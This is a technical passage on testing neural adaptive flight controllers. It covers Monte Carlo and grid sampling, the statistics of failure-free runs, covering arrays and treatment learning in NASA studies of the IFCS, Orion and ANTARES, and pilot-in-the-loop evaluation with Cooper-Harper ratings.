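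The team would learn little from many of those runs. If Mach number goes from 0.55 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1 and altitude from 15,000 to 35,000 feet in steps of 5,000, ten of the 25 combinations lie outside the IFCS limits on dynamic pressure, and the flight computers would disconnect the network in all 6,250 runs that use them. Also, only $3^6 = 729$ of the 15,625 runs keep every parameter away from its minimum and maximum, which helps if failures occur at the extremes but leaves the middle of the ranges thinly covered.

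A failure region narrower than the grid step can lie between grid points. If the region is half a step wide in each of the six parameters and equally likely to be anywhere in the grid's interior, the chance that it contains a grid point is $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64.

Even a grid with one parameter can prevent wrong conclusions drawn from too few test values. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues varied the canard multiplier from −0.5 to 2 in a simulation of the IFCS at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. At the negative end, the network clearly reduced the overshoot in pitch rate after the failure. At the positive end, where the disturbance was already smaller, it made almost no difference. Testing only positive values would have made the network seem useless for canard failures, and testing only −0.5 would have overstated its benefit.

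### Drawing the conditions at random

In Monte Carlo testing, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, runs the simulation, records whether the controller passed, and repeats. For the F-15, each draw could include errors in the aerodynamic data, sensor noise, and the angle and time at which the stabilator jams. ANCT could also do this by adding random numbers to its inputs and parameters.

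With random sampling, the number of runs no longer depends on the number of parameters. Random sampling also tests more values of each parameter. If only the stabilator angle matters, the grid's 15,625 runs test just five angles, while the same number of random runs test almost 15,625.

An engineer can also draw the controller's gains at random, but they need separate treatment because the team chooses them, whereas nobody knows in advance where a stabilator will jam. The team loads one adaptation gain before take-off, so if 2 per cent of runs fail and all the failures have a high gain, the 2 per cent is an average over gains the aircraft won't use. It is better to vary the gains first to find a good setting, then fix them and draw everything else at random.

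Stengel and Ryan, in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, used random draws to estimate the probability that a control system is unstable. For a linear system, the eigenvalues of a matrix determine whether a small disturbance will grow or die away, so a computer can draw the uncertain parameters, calculate the eigenvalues and count the unstable cases without simulating a flight. The parameters can follow a Gaussian distribution or vary in some other way between fixed bounds. If 30 of 10,000 draws were unstable, the estimate would be 0.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. A controller that is still learning needs full simulation runs instead.

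### What a clean result supports

Let $p$ be the probability that one randomly drawn run ends in failure. The run passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one draw in a thousand leads to failure, then $p = 0.001$, and 1,000 runs have a

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

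chance of finding it. More than a third of test campaigns of that size would finish without a single failure.

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 0.001, the team needs enough runs that a controller with $p = 0.001$ would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

That means 2,995 runs without a failure. The number of runs is approximately $n \approx 3/p$, so demonstrating a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. The 95 per cent confidence describes the test procedure, which would pass a controller with a failure probability of $p$ or more at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular controller is good enough.

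If one run fails and the team accepts the failure, it needs about 4,740 runs in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. If it changes the controller instead, it has to restart the count from zero because the earlier passes came from a different design. The IFCS team repeated a selection of its formal verification tests after a change to a configuration file, which would not be enough to keep a statistical claim of this kind.

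### The assumptions inside the percentage

The probability $p$ depends on the distribution of the test conditions. For example, a controller might fail only when the stabilator jams between +3.9 and +4 degrees from trim. If the test draws angles evenly from −4 to +4 degrees, 1.25 per cent of runs fail, and 1,000 runs are virtually certain to reveal the problem. If it draws them from a Gaussian distribution centred on trim with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, only about 0.08 per cent fail, and 1,000 runs have a 56 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If the controller fails only beyond 5 degrees, the first test can't reveal the problem, however many runs it includes.

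Engineers have little evidence for choosing between such distributions, because stabilators rarely jam and few records exist of those that did. It is therefore safest to read a run without failures as an upper bound on the failure rate under the assumed ranges and distributions. Jacklin notes that testing relies entirely on the engineer to identify the scenarios, which is still true when they are sampled at random.

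If all 2,995 runs use the same scripted stick movements, they are not fully independent. They provide 2,995 samples of jams and sensor errors but only one of piloting. The controller also has almost the same learning history in each run, so a campaign for an adaptive controller should also draw the manoeuvres before the failure at random.

Every run uses the same simulator, so adding runs cannot average out the simulator's mistakes, such as a missing delay between computers. Randomly varying the errors in the aerodynamic model helps only if the sampled ranges include the real error.

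Mathematical analysis can check some of the regions that random draws are likely to miss. In *Evaluation of Ares-I Control System Robustness to Uncertain Aerodynamics and Flex Dynamics*, Jang, Van Tassell and colleagues used Monte Carlo runs and two analytical methods to estimate how far uncertain parameters could move before a NASA rocket's control loop lost stability. One of the analytical methods, µ analysis, calculates a limit on the combined size of the errors that a linear model can tolerate. The result applies to every combination of errors within that limit, including very rare ones. Like the eigenvalue method, µ analysis applies to a neural network only when the network's weights are frozen.

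### Searching in the direction of danger

When a controller is good, most random test runs fall in regions where nothing goes wrong. RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation) was designed to find instability in as few runs as possible. According to Jacklin and colleagues, it connects to an existing nonlinear simulation and uses a gradient algorithm to find the direction of change in the uncertain parameters that reduces stability fastest.

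A simple search of this kind starts at one set of conditions and measures the stability margin. It then changes each parameter slightly in turn, measures the effect on the margin, moves all the parameters together in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, and repeats. With six parameters, each step takes about seven runs, so ten steps take about 70, compared with 15,625 for the grid.

This approach can miss the worst conditions overall, because the worst direction nearby may not lead to them. The table gives invented stability margins, in decibels, for a stabilator jammed at different angles from trim. A negative margin means the aircraft is unstable.

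| Angle | −4° | −3° | −2° | −1° | 0° | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

A search that starts at 0 degrees finds a lower margin at −1 than at +1, so it moves left. It stops at −2 degrees, where the margins on both sides are higher, and reports a worst margin of 4 decibels. It never tests the unstable angle at 3 degrees.

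A grid with 2-degree steps would also miss the instability, because it tests only −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 degrees, and all five runs pass. But the margin at 4 degrees is only 1 decibel, which is a clear warning, and a search that starts there finds the unstable angle in one step. If the margin changes steadily between the values in the table, the unstable region is about two-thirds of a degree wide, and five random draws would have a 35 per cent chance of landing in it at least once.

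It therefore makes sense to begin with a coarse grid or some random draws and then search from the points with the lowest margins. Jacklin and colleagues note that RASCLE can work within a Monte Carlo evaluation. ANCT offered a genetic algorithm as another remedy. Such an algorithm starts with many sets of conditions, keeps those with the worst scores, mixes their values, makes small random changes and tests the resulting sets. Keeping many candidates makes it less likely to get stuck in one place, but it needs more runs and still isn't guaranteed to find the worst case.

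The safety monitors complicate any search on the IFCS because the predicted loads may fall sharply once a monitor disconnects the network. A search guided only by loads would then treat those conditions as safer and move away from them. The score therefore has to count an unwanted disengagement as a failure, even when the loads are low.

A search also gives no estimate of how often failures occur, because it is designed to find bad conditions. If 20 of its 70 runs fail, that fraction reflects how effective the search was. Estimating the probability of failure requires a separate set of random runs.

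He, Lee and Davies argue in *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* that purely empirical testing suits simple systems that behave roughly linearly and leave abnormal flight conditions to a human. A network that learns to fly a damaged aircraft meets neither criterion. An emulator is a fast statistical model, fitted to a limited number of simulator runs, that predicts results for conditions that have not been simulated. Engineers can use it to choose the next runs, but its predictions are weakest where behaviour changes abruptly between the runs it was fitted to.

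### Directed and random tests of an elevator controller

*Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) compares directed and random testing on a model of an aircraft's elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch. Each of the two elevators has two hydraulic actuators, and a simpler backup control law takes over if the outer actuators or their hydraulics fail. The controller has no neural network, but the model has 426 internal state variables, so its response depends heavily on what happened earlier in the run.

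When the pilot's command rises sharply and then stops rising for a set time, the elevator must settle close to the commanded position before a deadline. Bartocci and colleagues converted this requirement into a diagram of 241 states, each marking how far a run has progressed through the requirement. The tests aim to cover these states, one of which represents a violation.

The directed method chooses a state that no test has reached and works out a route to it. At some points on the route, the tester can choose an input that guarantees progress whatever the controller does. At others, progress depends on the controller's response, so the method uses particle swarm optimisation, which tries many inputs and shifts them towards the most promising ones.

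| Method | Runs | States reached |
|---|---|---|
| Directed, no limit on runs | 12,986 | 110 |
| Directed, at most 1,000 runs | up to 1,000 | 38 to 50 |
| Random | 12,000 | 10 |

The directed method also found a violation of the requirement in 32 runs when Bartocci and colleagues gave it the violation as its only target. A standard search with the same optimiser found none in 12,000 runs. That search adjusted all 40 values of the pilot's command at once, guided only by how close each run came to a violation. Building the command one step at a time, as the directed method does, evidently made the problem much easier.

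The random tests were a weak baseline, however. They drew each of the 40 values independently, so the command jumped about constantly. The requirement concerns a command that stops rising. If it had to do so for ten successive values, independent draws would produce such a sequence from any given starting point only about once in 3.6 million attempts. (The requirement tolerates very small rises, which would improve the odds somewhat.) Random tests made of steps and doublets, with random sizes and times, would be more like a pilot's inputs and would probably have covered more. In Monte Carlo testing of the F-15, the choice of what to randomise can matter more than the number of runs.

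The directed tests' 46 per cent coverage is also hard to interpret because some of the 131 remaining states may be impossible for this controller to reach. Bartocci and colleagues demonstrate this problem with two tiny systems tested against one specification. The correct system reached only 40 per cent of the states after 390 runs, and no test could have reached more. The faulty one reached all of them in 133 runs, including the state that represents a violation. Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that a search's failure to reach a state doesn't prove that the state is unreachable.

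### Sampling the weights as well as the inputs

All of these methods choose the conditions of a run, which then determine the network's weights. Two very different sets of conditions could produce nearly the same weights, and the second run would then add little. Broderick (2005), in *Adaptive verification for an on-line learning neural-based flight control system*, proposed examining the weights directly. The study concerned the sigma-pi network of the IFCS and was part of a doctoral project still under way at the time.

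Broderick objected that earlier work applied linear methods to a nonlinear problem. Broderick planned to connect a MATLAB simulation of the network to a simulated aircraft, fly a series of test flights, and analyse the resulting weights statistically. The statistics would then be used to analyse the network's complexity and to extract "if-then" rules describing its behaviour. One such rule might be that the weight on a certain input lies between 0.5 and 0.7 whenever the airspeed is below a certain value. Broderick left it to later work to show that the weights were stable and converged.

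That same year, Jacklin and colleagues doubted that rule extraction could be used to judge networks that keep learning in operation. A rule extracted from simulated flights describes the weights those flights produced, and a new kind of damage may produce different weights.

The statistical part of the plan is useful even without the rules. Recording the weights at the end of thousands of random runs would show each weight's range and which weights tend to rise and fall together. Engineers could then start new tests from recorded sets of weights instead of from zero. Unlike sets chosen by hand, these would all have come from simulated flights. Engineers could also count how many new regions of weights each further thousand runs reached. If the count had fallen almost to zero, more runs of the same kind would add little, and it would be better to change the manoeuvres or the failures.

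## Covering combinations of parameters and locating the failures

Testing every combination of parameter values soon takes too many runs, and random sampling doesn't guarantee that any particular combination is tested. Engineers can instead choose runs that cover every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, at least once. NASA researchers applied this method to a version of the IFCS controller in 2010, and more than half of their runs produced invalid numbers.

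### How one run covers many combinations

Combination coverage is the share of all value combinations of $t$ parameters that occur in at least one test. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) gives an example with four tests of four settings, each set to 0 or 1.

| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
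| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four settings form six pairs, and each pair can take four values (00, 01, 10 and 11), which makes 24 combinations. The tests contain 19 of them, or 79 per cent. No test sets both a and b to 1, for example. Each test covers one combination for each of the six pairs, so a few tests can cover many combinations. Five are enough for all 24: one with every setting at 0, and four with a single 0 in a different place each time. Testing every combination of all four settings would take 16 tests.

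Kuhn and colleagues also define a stricter measure, which counts a pair of settings only if all four combinations of their values occur in the tests. Two of the six pairs qualify (b with d, and c with d), so the same four tests score 33 per cent.

A covering array is a set of tests that reaches 100 per cent coverage for a chosen $t$. Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues, in *Parametric Analysis of ANTARES Re-entry Guidance Algorithms Using Advanced Test Generation*, describe a program that builds such arrays. For 20 settings with two values each, it covers all pairs in 11 tests and all triples in 26, while testing every combination would take 1,048,576 tests. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of parameters. Covering all pairs takes 19 tests for 13 parameters with three values each, and 48 tests for 1,000 such parameters.

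Engineers can also measure the combination coverage of tests they wrote for other reasons. Kuhn and colleagues did this for more than 7,000 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables, and found that the tests contained every combination of values for 82 per cent of variable pairs. The IFCS team's 28 test combinations would score much lower, covering at most about 15 per cent of the 182 pairs of failure and network version on the published menus.

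### Why a few parameters might be enough

Records of past failures support testing only pairs or triples of parameter values. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a data-management system under development at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. A single parameter value was enough to trigger 67 per cent of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93 per cent, and three or fewer triggered 98 per cent. The paper compared these figures with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server, and found no failure that needed more than six conditions.

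If no fault in a program needs more than $t$ parameters to trigger it, testing all combinations of $t$ parameters is as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues say this holds only if the parameters have a small set of discrete values and the program's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. NIST's guidance page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, still recommends the approach, with the caveat that it cannot guarantee finding every defect.

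The records may also make failures look simpler than they are. They contain only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and a failure that needs eight conditions is less likely to be noticed or explained. Of the 342 medical-device recalls in one of the studies, only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. In another study, of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, testing all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of the faults that affected the correctness of plans or the search for them, but only about half of those in the planning engine and its interfaces.

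The condition about sequences is the harder one to meet for a neural flight controller, because an array that varies only speed, altitude and stabilator angle does not vary what the network learned before the failure. One remedy is to treat the manoeuvres flown before the failure as parameters too. Suppose each run begins with three manoeuvres, each chosen from a list of five, and also varies six other parameters with five values each. The nine parameters have 10,500 three-way combinations of values, while testing every combination of all nine would take 1,953,125 runs. An array that covers the three-way combinations would include every possible sequence of three manoeuvres from the list, although the networks would still learn from only five kinds of manoeuvre.

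### The 487 runs of 2010

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) tested a Simulink model of an IFCS direct adaptive controller. Engineers had used this 2001 model as a research tool for understanding neural networks, and a different version flew. The researchers planted no errors in the model and did not know whether it contained any.

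The tests varied 11 controller settings: eight parameters of the proportional-integral-derivative part and three learning gains of the networks. Each setting's range had five bins. For each run, the test generator chose a bin for each setting, and the computer then drew a random value from that bin.

The aim was to cover every combination of three bins. The number of ways to choose three settings from 11 is

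$$\binom{11}{3} = \frac{11 \times 10 \times 9}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 165$$

Each of these triples of settings has $5^3 = 125$ combinations of bins, so there are

$$165 \times 125 = 20{,}625$$

targets to cover. The full grid would need

$$5^{11} = 48{,}828{,}125$$

runs. The generator covered all 20,625 targets in 487. Since every run covers 165 targets at once, no method could have managed with fewer than 125 runs, and the 487 runs covered each target about four times on average. Each run simulated 10 seconds of flight, so the whole set amounted to 81 minutes. The full grid would have amounted to more than 15 years.

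In every run, the simulated pilot made one set of doublets in pitch, roll and yaw at the same time. Thompson and colleagues had no requirements document for the model, so they wrote their own list of failures. A run failed if the aircraft rolled faster than 200 degrees per second, pitched faster than 110 or yawed faster than 30. It also failed if, within one time step, the sideslip changed by more than 5 degrees, the angle of attack by more than 30 degrees or the height by more than 1,000 feet. These last three limits are extremely loose, because a time step lasted only 0.005 seconds. A change of 30 degrees in that time is 6,000 degrees per second, which no aircraft could survive, so these checks could detect arithmetic errors but not poor flying.

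The last item on the list was any output that became infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer records when a calculation, such as infinity divided by infinity, has no defined result. Slightly more than half of the runs failed, and these produced NaN.

NaN is especially harmful in a controller that learns. Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so a weight that becomes NaN remains NaN until something resets it. Shrinking the weights slightly each frame, as Generation 2a did, would not clear it. NaN can also get past a carelessly written safety monitor. The comparison "command > 300" is false when the command is NaN, so a monitor that disengages the network only when the comparison is true would leave the network connected. The safer design disengages the network unless the command is confirmed to be within its limits.

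### From a suspicious gain to an exponential

Half the runs had failed, but with 11 settings changing at once, an engineer couldn't tell which setting made the difference by comparing two runs. So Thompson and colleagues used a treatment learner called TAR3, a program that searches for the smallest set of restrictions on the inputs that most changes the mix of results. A restriction might be "keep this gain between 0.2 and 0.3", and a set of them is called a treatment, by analogy with medicine.

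TAR3 scores a treatment by its lift. Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues, in *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*, define this as

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_C U_C f_C}{\sum_C U_C F_C}$$

where $C$ stands for a class of result, $U_C$ is a score the engineer gives to that class, $F_C$ is the share of all runs in the class, and $f_C$ is its share among the runs that satisfy the treatment. To hunt for failures, the engineer can give failed runs a score of 1 and successful runs a score of 0. The lift is then the failure rate under the treatment divided by the overall failure rate. If half of all runs fail, a treatment under which 90 per cent fail has a lift of 1.8, and no treatment can exceed 2.

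The search allowed rules with up to four settings, but only one setting was significantly linked to NaN on its own. This was a gain in the roll controller, normally set to 0.5, which the tests had varied between 0.1 and 0.6. When the gain was between 0.54 and 0.60, fewer than 10 per cent of the runs succeeded.

The rule was a clue to the cause of the failures, but forbidding those values would not have fixed the controller. If the five bins were equally wide, about 12 per cent of the runs, or 58, had a gain in that range. More than 243 runs failed, so at least three-quarters of the failures must have occurred outside it. Thompson and colleagues report that failures were almost as common as successes outside the range, and that no value of the gain was safe.

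The second clue was that none of the same 487 runs produced NaN when repeated without the neural networks. Together, the two clues suggested that the NaNs came from the network that adjusted the roll command.

The researchers had also tried to check the whole program with MCP, a model checker that works directly on C and C++ code. MCP ran out of memory during its first pass through the simulation loop, while the networks were still learning. With the networks removed, it completed several passes before running out. The clues let the researchers narrow the check. They recorded the roll network's inputs and outputs in Simulink and soon found a time step at which all the inputs were ordinary numbers but the output was NaN. They then ran MCP on only the roll network's code, with those inputs.

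This time the model checker reached the failure and listed the values that led to it. The code had passed a number to an exponential function without checking its size. A common formula in neural networks shows how this can go wrong:

$$\frac{e^x}{1 + e^x}$$

For large $x$, the correct answer is nearly 1. At $x = 710$, however, $e^x$ is larger than the largest number that 64-bit arithmetic can store, so the computer records infinity, then divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. Thompson and colleagues limited the value before taking the exponential, and the NaN results disappeared.

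The roll gain probably mattered because the roll controller's output fed into the network, so a higher gain could make the network's inputs larger. Executing all the code would not have exposed the fault, since a test with small inputs also executes the exponential.

### Combinations the array did not test

Finding this fault doesn't show that covering triples catches faults other methods miss, because the fault was too common. If half of all runs fail, ten random runs have less than a one in a thousand chance of all passing. Tracing hundreds of failed runs to a single line of code was harder and more useful than detecting the fault.

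The high failure rate also weakened the coverage. A run that produces NaN after two seconds still counts as covering all 165 of its triples, but the remaining eight seconds provide no usable information about them. The failures hid any other faults those runs would have revealed, and the complete set has to run again once the first fault is fixed.

Runs that cover every combination of three settings can still miss combinations of four. There are 330 ways to choose four settings from 11, each with 625 combinations of bins, which makes 206,250 combinations in total. Each run covers 330 of them, so 487 runs can cover at most 160,710, or 78 per cent, and only if no two runs cover the same combination. If the runs overlapped about as much as random ones do, they covered around 54 per cent.

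The tests can also miss failures that occur in only a small part of a bin. Suppose the controller fails only when three particular gains are all in the top tenth of their top bins. The array guarantees that those three bins occur together, and they do so about four times on average. Each time, the chance that all three random values fall in the top tenth is one in 1,000, so the tests would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of finding the failure.

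Thompson and colleagues varied the controller's gains rather than the flight conditions, although their model could freeze any control surface at any position. Every run used the same stick inputs and lasted only 10 seconds, which was too short to expose a slowly growing weight. They could not determine whether the missing limit was a design error or a programming error because they did not have the requirements. They warned that a NaN in a controller could have been fatal on a real aircraft.

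The same method would suit flight conditions and failures. The earlier grid example needed 15,625 runs for six parameters with five values each. A known arrangement covers every combination of values for any three of those parameters in 125 runs, or about an hour of simulated flight at 30 seconds each. Each pair of values from two different parameters occurs in five of those runs, so the ten combinations of Mach number and altitude outside the limits on dynamic pressure would make 50 of the 125 runs unusable. The generator that Gundy-Burlet and colleagues describe can exclude forbidden combinations in advance and find other runs for the three-way combinations that would have been lost.

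### Treatment learning in spacecraft simulations

NASA had already used covering arrays and TAR3 together on spacecraft with conventional control software. One study used the ANTARES simulation of a capsule returning from the Moon by skip re-entry, in which it dips into the atmosphere, rises out again and then descends to its landing zone. Orion later flew this manoeuvre on Artemis I (Rea, McNamara and Kane, *Orion Artemis I Entry Performance*). The simulation had between 24 and 61 inputs in these tests, and the researchers ran both arrays that covered every three-way combination of input values and sets of 1,000 random runs.

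They labelled the quarter of the runs that landed closest to the target "best" and used TAR3 to find which inputs mattered. It selected two of the 24 inputs, c and f. The share of best landings rose from 25 to 82 per cent when c was in the lowest third of its range and f in the highest third of its range, and to 79 per cent when these positions were reversed.

Two good regions in opposite corners suggest a diagonal band, and a plot of the two inputs did show good landings from corner to corner. TAR3 had missed most of the band because each of its rules describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. If landings are good whenever c and f add up to about 1, a run with both at 0.5 is also good, but neither box contains it. This matters more when the band consists of failures, because engineers who avoid only the boxes would still fly in the rest of the band.

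Gundy-Burlet and colleagues reply that nobody would have drawn the plot without TAR3, because 24 inputs make 276 possible pairs. They recall that one of them once took 2,230 plots home for a weekend to look for the factors that mattered, and soon gave up. They propose using TAR3 to choose the inputs, then having people, or a program that groups similar runs, examine the shape of the region.

The hover test vehicle was a small prototype lunar lander that flew on compressed gas from a pair of scuba tanks. Of 1,000 random simulation runs, 656 met all the requirements. The vehicle strayed more than 3 metres from its position in 258 runs, landed faster than 4 metres per second in 167, and moved sideways at more than 1 metre per second on landing in 49. Some runs broke more than one limit. TAR3 linked the failures to a combination of four inputs: the vehicle's mass, the sideways position of its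 centre of gravity, one of its moments of inertia and its initial tilt.

The team turned this result into flight rules. It restricted the initial orientation, measured the centre of gravity more carefully and reduced the mass by lowering the tank pressure for the first free flight. The flights succeeded, but this doesn't prove that the rules were necessary, since nobody flew the vehicle in the conditions they excluded. The result involved four inputs, so an array that covers only triples would not guarantee a run with all four in the dangerous ranges.

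### Failure-prone pairs in the Orion simulations

For the Orion capsule's first test flight, Pressburger, Hoelscher and colleagues built a tool that searched ordinary Monte Carlo results for influential inputs (*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Orion GNC*). Each set of results had 3,000 runs and about 200 inputs. They kept TAR3 mainly to confirm the results of simpler measures.

One measure moves a window along the range of an input and calculates the share of successful runs inside it. If that share stays close to the overall success rate, the input has little influence. For pairs of inputs, the tool compares the actual success rate in a square window with the rate it would expect if the two inputs acted separately. Suppose 80 per cent of all runs succeed, but only 60 per cent succeed at a certain value of the first input and 60 per cent at a certain value of the second. If the two effects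 are independent, the expected rate where both values occur is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.8} = 0.45$$

An actual rate of 10 per cent would mean that the two inputs worsen each other's effects. The tool found such an interaction in the temperature of the capsule's rear shell, where failures formed a diagonal band across a plot of pitching moment and centre of gravity. Looking at each input alone would not have revealed it.

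Locating a failure in this way takes far more runs than triggering it once. Each square window spanned a quarter of each input's range, so if the inputs are evenly spread, a window holds a sixteenth of the 3,000 runs, or about 188. With three inputs, a window would hold about 47 runs, and with four, about 12, which is too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

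Pressburger and colleagues also trained fast statistical models to predict the simulator's results, but none was accurate enough to replace it. When given all 192 inputs, two of the methods predicted the capsule's angle to the airflow before parachute deployment no better than always guessing the average.

As Orion's software improved, too few runs failed for the tool to find a pattern. The team therefore tightened each requirement until between 10 and 30 per cent of the runs failed, assuming that whatever caused these artificial failures would also cause the real ones. This was not always true. Under the tightened limit on landing accuracy, failures became more common as the pitching moment decreased, but the three runs that missed the target by much more than the rest had high pitching moments. A high pitching moment reduces the capsule's lift, which narrows the usual scatter of landings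 but leaves the capsule less able to steer back when it is badly off course. For the same reason, a team that tightened a load limit for a damaged F-15 to get more failures would need to examine its few worst runs separately.

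## Testing with pilots in the simulator

Most of the simulation runs described so far used preset stick movements, which show how the aircraft responds but not whether a pilot could fly it. Burken and colleagues used such inputs to compare the simulated F-15 with its networks on and off. With the right stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, the networks reduced the unwanted change in load factor during a roll command by about 40 per cent. The comparison was fair because the stick moved identically in both runs, but the script included no inputs to level the wings after the failure. A pilot would have levelled them, and those corrections would have changed the errors from which the networks learned.

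### Two controllers that adapt to each other

In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) describe the pilot as an adaptive controller who can get much the same performance from aircraft with very different characteristics. For example, if a jammed stabilator halves the aircraft's response to the stick, the pilot soon learns to move the stick twice as far.

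That can cause trouble when a neural network is compensating for the same failure. The delayed feedback loop used earlier to explain computer delays also works for a pilot who is correcting a pitch error. The loop gain $K$ is now the pilot's gain multiplied by the aircraft's response, and the delay $\tau$ is mostly the pilot's. With an illustrative delay of 0.3 seconds, the loop is stable only if

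$$K < \frac{\pi}{2 \times 0.3} \approx 5.2$$

| Moment | Pilot's gain | Aircraft's response | Loop gain $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Stabilator jams | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pilot compensates | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Network restores the response | 6 | 1 | 6 |

In the last row, the loop is unstable until the pilot relaxes. Both corrections were sensible, and either would have been harmless alone. A script can't reveal this problem because it doesn't react to errors. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* reports that flights of adaptive controllers at NASA revealed a potential for pilot-induced oscillations.

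A pilot's skill can also hide a bad aircraft. Cooper and Harper warn that measured performance in a task may barely change while the pilot works much harder and has less attention left for other duties. Stick movements reveal physical effort, but mental effort is much harder to measure, so they considered the pilot's own judgement necessary.

### The Cooper-Harper procedure

Cooper and Harper define handling qualities as the characteristics of an aircraft that govern how easily and precisely a pilot can perform the tasks its role requires. The test team first defines a task and sets standards for desired and adequate performance. In formation flying, for instance, desired performance might mean staying within 5 feet of the correct position, and adequate performance within 10 feet.

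After flying the task, the pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the aircraft was controllable. If not, the rating is 10. The second is whether its handling qualities were acceptable. If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. The third is whether they were satisfactory without improvement. If they were, the rating is 1 to 3; if not, it is 4 to 6. The pilot then chooses a number within the group according to the effort required.

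| Rating | Pilot's judgement | Usual handling-quality level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Satisfactory | Level 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Acceptable, but needs improvement | Level 2 |
| 7 to 9 | Controllable, but unacceptable for the task | Level 3 |
| 10 | Control lost during the task | Outside the levels |

The levels come from military flying-quality standards, and engineers usually put the boundaries between them at average ratings of 3.5 and 6.5. The designers of the IFCS reference models aimed for Level 1.

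A Cooper-Harper rating applies to the whole test situation, including the cockpit displays, the turbulence and the pilot's stress, so the same controller could get a 3 in a gentle turn and a 7 in close formation. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) therefore treats the rating, the pilot's comments and the measured performance as parts of one result.

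Average ratings can be misleading because the scale ranks aircraft, but the steps between ratings are not necessarily equal. Ratings of 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 from five pilots average 6.6, and so do ratings of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10, even though the 10 means that one pilot lost control.

### Twelve pilots in a simulated airliner

Before the Generation 2 flights, NASA's Ames Research Center tested a related neural controller on simulated transport aircraft. *Intelligent Control Approaches for Aircraft Applications*, by KrishnaKumar and Gundy-Burlet, describes these tests, which Kaneshige and Gundy-Burlet had published in 2001. The simulator had a moving cockpit and represented a twin-engined jet about the size of a Boeing 757. If the normal control surfaces reached their limits, the controller could use other surfaces and the engines.

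Six NASA test pilots flew selected manoeuvres, approaches and landings, and three two-person airline crews flew complete flights from take-off to landing. The researchers froze control surfaces at neutral or offset positions, shifted the centre of gravity, and introduced special controller failures to measure how much the adaptation helped. For comparison, the pilots also flew a simple cable-driven system and a conventional fly-by-wire system. The conventional system was the more useful baseline, because any modern fly-by-wire controller might outperform the cable-driven system even without adaptation.

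In the controller-failure tests, the average rating improved with adaptation from 6.7 to 3.8 for sideways control and from 6.6 to 4.2 for pitch. Both averages moved from Level 3 to Level 2, and pilots commented on a "big difference". These failures were designed to expose the effect of adaptation, so the improvement does not apply directly to a jammed tail.

In the example that KrishnaKumar and Gundy-Burlet publish, the pilot flew a set of manoeuvres without adaptation, then with an untrained network, and then with the trained network. The errors shrank each time, but the pilot was also getting more practice. Flying the set again without adaptation at the end would have separated the two effects, because any improvement due to practice would have remained.

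KrishnaKumar and Gundy-Burlet also claim that the system could significantly increase survival rates, but they don't say how many of these tests ended in safe landings or crashes. The next Ames study has some figures of this kind.

### Landing a Boeing 747 with its tail frozen

*Control Reallocation Strategies for Damage Adaptation in Transport Class Aircraft* (Gundy-Burlet, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2003) reports tests of a neural controller in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with three NASA test pilots and one airline pilot. With every tail surface frozen at trim, only one pilot landed using the aircraft's normal controls, and that pilot had long experience of steering with engine thrust. All the pilots landed safely with the neural controller, even in poor visibility and when ordered at 500 feet to switch to the neighbouring runway.

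If all four pilots tried both systems, three of them failed with the normal system and succeeded with the neural one, and none did the reverse. Three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so the statistical evidence is weak. But the physical explanation is convincing. The normal system had no working surface for controlling pitch, and the neural system controlled it by moving the ailerons on both wings together.

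This also means that learning was not the main reason for the safe landings. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues note that the neural controller would have offered no significant benefit in this failure without the ability to reassign surfaces. A fixed controller with the same ability might also have saved the aircraft, and testing one would have shown how much the learning contributed.

The researchers measured workload by the movement of the control column. With the tail frozen and the neural controller on, the pilots deflected the column less in pitch than in a healthy 747, but moved it faster. Gundy-Burlet and colleagues attribute the extra speed to dead bands, which are ranges of column movement that produce no response.

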